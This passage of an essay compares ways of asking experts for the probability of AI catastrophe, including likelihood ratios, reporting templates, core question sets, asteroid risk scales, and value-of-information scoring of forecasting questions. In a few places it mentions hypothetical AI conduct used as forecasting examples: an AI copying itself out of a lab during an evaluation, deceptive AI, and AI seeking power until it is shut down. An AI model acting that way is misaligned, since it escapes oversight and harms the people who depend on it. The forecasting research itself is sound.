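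People can also agree on the value of a piece of evidence while disagreeing about much else. One LessWrong commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Two people who learn that the first digit is 3 can both rule out nine tenths of the combinations, even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks ten.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* comes close to following this advice, because its writer, Liam Robins, explains what moved him from 3.38%. In odds, the rise corresponds to evidence of about 6 to 1 in favour of doom. But he was also encouraged that several incidents in the past year prompted AI companies and governments to act, because he had worried that the world would not respond to smaller AI incidents in time. If that evidence alone favoured safety by 2 to 1, the rest must have favoured doom by about 12 to 1. A reader who saw only the two percentages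 wouldn't know that any of the evidence was reassuring.

### Limits of sharing evidence

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation* proposes that people state likelihood ratios as routinely as probabilities, but raises the concern that pieces of evidence are often correlated. AI researchers mostly read about the same experiments and incidents. If ten of them each treat one incident as 2 to 1 evidence of danger, multiplying their ratios gives 1,024 to 1, even though the incident is only 2 to 1 evidence.

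A more basic difficulty is that much of today's evidence may not favour either side. In a discussion of *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, one participant compares the hypothesis that deceptive AI will destroy humanity with the hypothesis that institutions will keep AI safe. If both predict exactly the same events up to now, the likelihood ratio is 1 however much data people collect, so people who share all their evidence will still disagree as much as they did at the start. This is an extreme case, since the hypotheses probably differ about some current events, such as how governments respond to incidents.

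They will then have to discuss their starting points, which the critic's method leaves out. Starting points often contain evidence, such as how frequently widespread species go extinct. If a man says he has a 62% chance of being murdered next year, his friends should ask what has happened to him, but they should also mention the murder rate.

Likelihood ratios alone are also little use to a minister who hasn't studied the subject. After hearing about the same technique, the pessimist in the example puts the risk at 90% and the woman puts it at 1%. The likelihood ratio is eleven to one in favour of safety for both, but only the pessimist has reason to support emergency measures.

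Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, refused to give an interviewer his p(doom). He said he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that the custom of asking for "off-the-cuff numbers" makes them seem more important than they are.

Such numbers can be unstable. In a comment on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that his widely quoted 90% chance of AI being safe might have been 80% or 95% at another time of day or with slightly different wording. The implied risk would then be 20% or 5%, a fourfold difference. But he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%, so his answer does rule out some values. An expert in Nanda's position could similarly give a wide range.

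His second reason is an argument against asking people for numbers on the spot, and it applies less to a survey that gives them time to think. Refusals can also distort a survey. Suppose 30 of 100 experts confidently give catastrophe a 1% chance, another 30 confidently give it 50%, and the other 40 think it is around 10% but decline to answer. The published average will be 25.5%, but the average of all 100 would have been 19.3%.

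*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* reports that its writer, who worked for an AI safety organisation, had a p(doom) of 5 to 15%, held "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". The writer had also thought it ridiculous that an AI would decide to copy itself out of a laboratory during an evaluation. Asking the writer for evidence might have been especially useful, because that opinion was much easier to test than the percentage.

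### Which proposals replace a probability

Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence for the risk is and how strong the evidence against it is. Answers to the two added questions would help a government decide whether to pay for more research before acting. No one has to adopt his formula or choose between Dempster's and Yager's rules to answer them.

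People who want to know what the other person would do can ask the minimum-policy question instead of asking for p(doom). A government comparing policies still needs probabilities, because it has to know how much risk each policy would leave.

Of the three replacements, sharing evidence works best for researchers trying to learn from each other, because they can examine the evidence without agreeing on a final figure. A survey organiser or a minister also needs the final figure, because neither can work it out from a list of what changed people's minds.

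People who share evidence still have to say which outcome it concerns. For example, if researchers discovered that advanced AI systems reliably develop a slight concern for human survival, that might be strong evidence against extinction but no evidence against takeover.

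## Ways to share some questions without imposing one

Three options fall between a single common question and no standard at all: the reporting rule, the core set, and a full grid of questions covering every combination of outcome, date and condition. Each gives readers more to compare than the one before it but takes more of the respondents' time.

### A one-sentence template

A reporting rule could take the form of a sentence with gaps:

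> I put the chance at ___ that ___ will happen by ___ because of ___, assuming ___.

The gaps are for a probability, an event, a date, a cause and a condition. The event has to be something observers could recognise, which rules out "a terrible outcome". Someone with no particular assumption can write "assuming nothing about what people do" as the condition. Dahlgren's *The spectrum of views on AI safety* gives an example that comes close: the probability of gradual disempowerment from power-seeking AI within the next decade, with an assumption about regulation.

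Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly" supplies a probability and, from the context, AI as the cause. Here are two invented ways of completing the sentence:

- I put the chance at 25% that humanity will go extinct by 2050 because of AI systems acting against human wishes, assuming nothing about what people do.
- I put the chance at 25% that either AI systems or a dictator using them will hold power that nobody can take back by 2100 because of AI, assuming no country slows its development.

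Someone who believed the second sentence might give extinction by 2050 only a 2% chance. Only Amodei can say whether either is close to what he meant. A journalist who couldn't ask him could still follow the rule by reporting that he gave no outcome or date.

The template lets people estimate whatever they like, but it adds about twenty words. Even that is too much for some conversations. Dahlgren thinks a person who asks for a p(doom) at a cocktail party usually just wants to hear general views on AI safety.

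Few published estimates would be comparable, even among those that follow the rule. Suppose fifty experts each chose one of four outcomes, one of three dates and one of two conditions. Each of the 24 possible combinations would get only about two answers on average.

### A core set, as in medicine

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem. If one trial of an arthritis drug measures pain and another measures joint swelling, nobody can combine their results. The COMET Initiative (Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials) promotes core outcome sets, which are short lists of outcomes that every trial in a given area should measure and report, along with any others the researchers choose.

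Many trials do not measure every outcome on these lists. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, looked for studies of how often trials had used each of 337 published core sets and found such studies for only 17. The share of trials measuring a full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. Studies had measured full use for eleven sets, and for eight of these at least one study found a share of 20% or less.

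*Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake* (Shorey, Williamson and Dodd, 2025) added figures for two less common diseases, based on what researchers planned to measure when they registered their trials.

| Disease | Outcomes in the core set | Trials covering the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord injury | 1 | 3% |
| Hidradenitis suppurativa (a skin disease) | 6 | 63% (12 of 19) |
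| Rheumatoid arthritis | 7, plus 1 for long trials | up to 82% |
| Bronchiectasis (a lung disease) | 18 | 0% (0 of 24) |

A list of 18 outcomes is probably too long, but shortening it may not be enough. The bronchiectasis researchers marked five of their outcomes as priorities, but only one trial in 24 planned to measure all five. Few trials measured even the single outcome for spinal cord injury.

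Another obstacle is that researchers may not know a core set exists. In the one study that asked them directly, most of those who hadn't measured the full set had been unaware of it when they designed their trials. *In-depth qualitative interviews identified barriers and facilitators* (Hughes, Williamson and Young, 2022), which drew on interviews with 13 lead investigators, also concluded that awareness and understanding helped. Official support may help too. *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation* notes that use of the rheumatoid arthritis set, which dates from 1994, increased after American and European drug regulators endorsed it in 1996 and 1998.

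These figures may exaggerate the influence of core sets, because they include trials that would have measured the same outcomes anyway. In one group of trials of opioids for chronic pain, 99% measured pain, which they would surely have done without a core set. Only 7% measured how well patients got on with other people, which was also in the set.

A core set would be easier to promote for AI than in medicine, because only a few organisations run large surveys on AI risk and they could agree on the wording in one meeting. The medical evidence suggests keeping the set short and getting those organisations to commit to it before publishing it.

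The comparison with medicine stops holding once there are results to interpret. Combining ten good trials gives a better estimate of what a drug does to patients, while combining ten surveys gives a better estimate only of what experts believe, and they may all be wrong. Doctors can also discover that a core set has left out something important, because patients keep reporting it. If a core set for AI left out permanent disempowerment, there would be no series of past cases to reveal the mistake.

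### Two scales for asteroids

Astronomers use one scale to tell the public about dangerous asteroids and another among themselves. The public one, the Torino scale, runs from 0 to 10 in whole numbers and depends on the chance of an impact and the energy it would release. The Palermo scale, for specialists, also takes account of the date. Its value is

log₁₀ [p ÷ (f × T)],

where p is the probability of the impact, f is the yearly frequency of impacts at least as powerful, and T is the number of years until the possible impact. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as dangerous as all the other objects of that size or larger that might hit Earth in the meantime. A value of −2 means it is a hundredth as dangerous.

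In February 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 3% chance of hitting Earth in December 2032, with enough energy to devastate a city. It reached level 3 on the Torino scale. Impacts of that energy have a yearly chance of very roughly 0.6%, or 4.8% over eight years, so the asteroid's Palermo value was about log₁₀(3 ÷ 4.8) = −0.2. If the possible impact had been 80 years away, the Torino level would have been the same, but the Palermo value would have been about −1.2.

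The two scales don't contradict each other, because astronomers calculate both from the same information. People who publish AI estimates could likewise give the public one or two figures, such as the chances of extinction and of takeover by 2100, and give specialists the full set of answers those figures came from.

A single danger level for AI would be much harder to justify. The Palermo scale needs the usual frequency of impacts, which astronomers estimate from craters and asteroid counts. AI has never taken over, so there is no usual frequency to use. Astronomers also agree on how to calculate an orbit, and new observations quickly settle most cases. The estimated chance of 2024 YR4 hitting Earth, for example, dropped almost to zero within about a week of its peak.

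Estimates of AI risk don't converge like this. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration remained far apart after eight weeks of discussion. A danger level based on their average would look official but match neither group's opinion.

### A grid of 24 questions

A survey meant to serve nearly everyone could have 24 questions, covering four outcomes by three dates under two conditions. The table shows one forecaster's answers to the twelve questions that assume no international agreement to limit AI. The other twelve would assume such an agreement.

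| Caused by AI, without an agreement | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| World population falls by at least a tenth | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| AI takeover | 3% | 15% | 12% |
| Any existential catastrophe | 2% | 18% | 30% |

Her answers are inconsistent in two places. She gives extinction by 2050 a 6% chance but gives the population falling by at least a tenth only 5%, although extinction would include such a fall. She also gives takeover a lower chance by 2100 than by 2050, although a longer horizon can't reduce the risk. Perhaps she read "by 2100" as "in 2100" and expected people to have regained control by then, in which case the check shows that she misunderstood the question.

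Her first column gives takeover by 2030 a higher chance than existential catastrophe, which looks wrong but makes sense if she thinks some takeovers would be temporary.

The full grid allows 28 checks of this kind. Sixteen compare one date with the next, and twelve compare extinction with the two wider outcomes that include it. One participant in the discussion of *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* counted such consistency checks among the main advantages of using numbers. But the checks only catch contradictions, so someone who wrote 10% in every cell without thinking would pass all 28.

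Two years after running the 2021 survey on the loss of the future's value, Rob Bensinger published *AI Views Snapshots* (2023), a grid-like chart of about a dozen statements for people to mark with probabilities. He hoped that concrete claims would replace arguments about which tribe someone belonged to. Several statements concerned "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. They covered whether it would exist by 2035 or by 2100, whether it could disempower humanity within ten years, and whether it would do so.

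Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, filled in the chart and thought STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but not by 2100. A reader asked whether this was a contradiction. Tang explained that human scientists would improve so much that AI would no longer be better than the best of them. The two answers are compatible only if "by 2100" means "in 2100".

Other statements were ambiguous even to careful readers. One was that if AI wiped out humanity and colonised the universe, the future would go about as well as if humanity had survived, or better. A reader imagined an AI future with a 1% chance of being great and a human future with a 40% chance, each being mediocre otherwise. They couldn't tell whether to answer 1%, the chance that the AI future is great, or 60%, roughly the chance that it is at least as good as the human one. The second figure assumes the two are independent, and it is high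 because both are mediocre most of the time. The more questions a designer asks, the more likely it is that at least one will be badly worded.

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* objected that a survey gets only "a couple questions" and that Bensinger's chart seemed too complex for regularly measuring opinion, though it might work as a one-time survey that took more effort. A grid with twice as many questions would be harder still. For *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) told participants to spend about 20 minutes on each question. At that rate, the grid would take eight hours. The researchers let busy experts choose whether to answer three questions or six.

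Survey designers could reduce the burden by giving each person only part of the grid. Suppose all 300 respondents answer two core questions and four more chosen at random from the other 22. Each core question gets 300 answers, and each of the others about 55. That is enough for rough averages, but the designers lose most of the consistency checks, since few people will have answered both questions in any given pair.

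### Choosing questions by how much people would learn

The grid treats all 24 questions as equally useful. McCaslin and colleagues instead looked for the questions whose answers would most change people's estimates. They fixed one outcome, AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and searched for earlier events that would make that outcome seem more or less likely.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. The interviewers usually asked for one event by each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, assuming each time that the earlier events had happened. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram of branching events with a probability of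 extinction at the end of each branch. The researchers then turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions.

For example, one interviewee imagined AI locking many people out of an important part of their lives. The finished question lists several ways this could happen by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing the assets of at least 1% of its population for more than a year.

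Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and the researchers used these quick answers to narrow the list. The superforecasters then carefully assessed 13 of the new questions and 10 popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Eleven experts who were concerned about AI also answered some of the questions.

The researchers scored each question by its value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. Write U for extinction and C for the earlier event. The distance between a new probability q and an old probability p is

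D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the forecaster doesn't change her mind. The value of information is the average distance she expects to move:

P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(no C) × D[P(U given no C), P(U)].

The researchers then divided this by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. The final score is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that she expects the question's answer to remove.

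One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance and gave the event in which AI locks people out a 0.5% chance. If it happened, he would raise his estimate of extinction a hundredfold, to 10%. If it didn't, his estimate would fall to about 0.05%. The calculation is

0.5% × 0.367 + 99.5% × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020,

compared with a maximum of 0.0079, so the score is 25%. A question can therefore score highly even when the event is very unlikely, provided it would change the estimate enough.

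The table shows the average scores for some of the questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the global response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of voting, money, travel or similar by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
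| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will become cheap to make (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI investment with little sign of safety by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI that looks well aligned exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 (from a platform) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among the superforecasters, the best platform question scored only 0.28%. The question was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Interview questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as platform questions for that year (p = 0.025). For later dates, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

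This is encouraging evidence for the method, but weaker than the ratio of nine suggests. The superforecaster with the 25% score raised the average for the lockout question from about 0.5% to 3.55%. One person's opinion was also a large part of why the question about a million deaths ranked first. The experts rated only two of the platform questions, and gave one of them, about AI matching human intelligence, the third-highest score of the 13 questions they saw. The platforms' questions might have done better in a full comparison using experts.

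The scores also depend on forecasts that people find hard to make. If someone gives an event a 50% chance, and gives extinction a 5% chance if that event happens, her overall estimate of the chance of extinction must be at least 2.5%. The superforecasters in the survey often broke this rule at first and were asked to revise their answers. Nobody knows how accurate such conditional forecasts are, even when they are consistent.

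Superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, while the experts also cared about whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI. A core set of shared questions chosen by either group alone would look uninformative to the other. The best compromise may be the question about developers shutting down an AI that seeks power. Of the 13 questions both groups saw, it ranked third among superforecasters and fourth among experts.

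Without questions like this, a core set has no answers that people can check before 2100. A survey could keep its questions on extinction and takeover and add two or three about earlier events, replacing each one after it resolves. But a designer can't use value of information to choose the final outcome. The researchers measured what people would learn about extinction, and if they had chosen takeover, signs of AI gaining political power without mass deaths might have ranked higher.

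The method is also labor-intensive. It took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and the quick first round was a poor guide to what the experts would find informative. The researchers picked one question due in 2030, about AI buying goods on its own, at random from the lower half of the first-round rankings, yet it came second among the experts' questions for that year. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using language models for some of the work.

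### Who would choose, and how long a bad choice would last

The obvious candidates to set a standard are the organisations that already run large surveys. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute has a regular panel. They have the respondents and the experience, and could adopt a core set of questions without anyone's permission. A government or a major research funder could then endorse it, as drug regulators did with the core set for rheumatoid arthritis.

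An AI company might ask forecasters about extinction, while a campaign group might ask the same forecasters about any existential catastrophe. The answers would lead to very different headlines, so it would be unwise to let either group choose the question. Medicine also has a precedent for consulting the people who bear the risk. When patients and health professionals disagreed about including "symptoms" in the core set for hidradenitis suppurativa, the steering committee sided with the patients and recommended measuring symptoms case by case.

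The longer a survey has used a question, the more reason its designers have to keep it, even if it is bad. The 2022 AI Impacts survey, for example, asked about outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". A clearer question would be easy to write, but its results would not be directly comparable with earlier ones. A question that somebody wrote in a hurry could therefore last for decades, especially if governments and newspapers come to rely on it.

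The problem is hard to avoid because stable wording is valuable. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study raised their estimates of the probability of extinction about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Because the definition had stayed the same, the researchers could be fairly sure that the forecasters' opinions had really changed.

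Designers can replace a question and still compare results across years if they ask both versions for a while. Suppose the average answer to the old question is 15% in 2026. In 2028, the designers randomly give half the respondents the old wording, which averages 18%, and the other half the new wording, which averages 12%. The average answer to the old question has risen by 3 points, and the new wording lowers the answer by 6. If the designers had asked only the new question in 2028, readers would have seen a fall from 15% to 12% and concluded that experts were less worried.

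Splitting the sample makes each average less precise, and the 6-point difference might not apply in other years. If people became more worried about takeover but not about extinction, the average answers to a broad question and a narrow one would move further apart. It is therefore safer to ask both versions in two or three surveys before dropping the old one. The designers could also announce from the start that they will review the wording every five years, so that nobody builds a policy that depends on it never changing.
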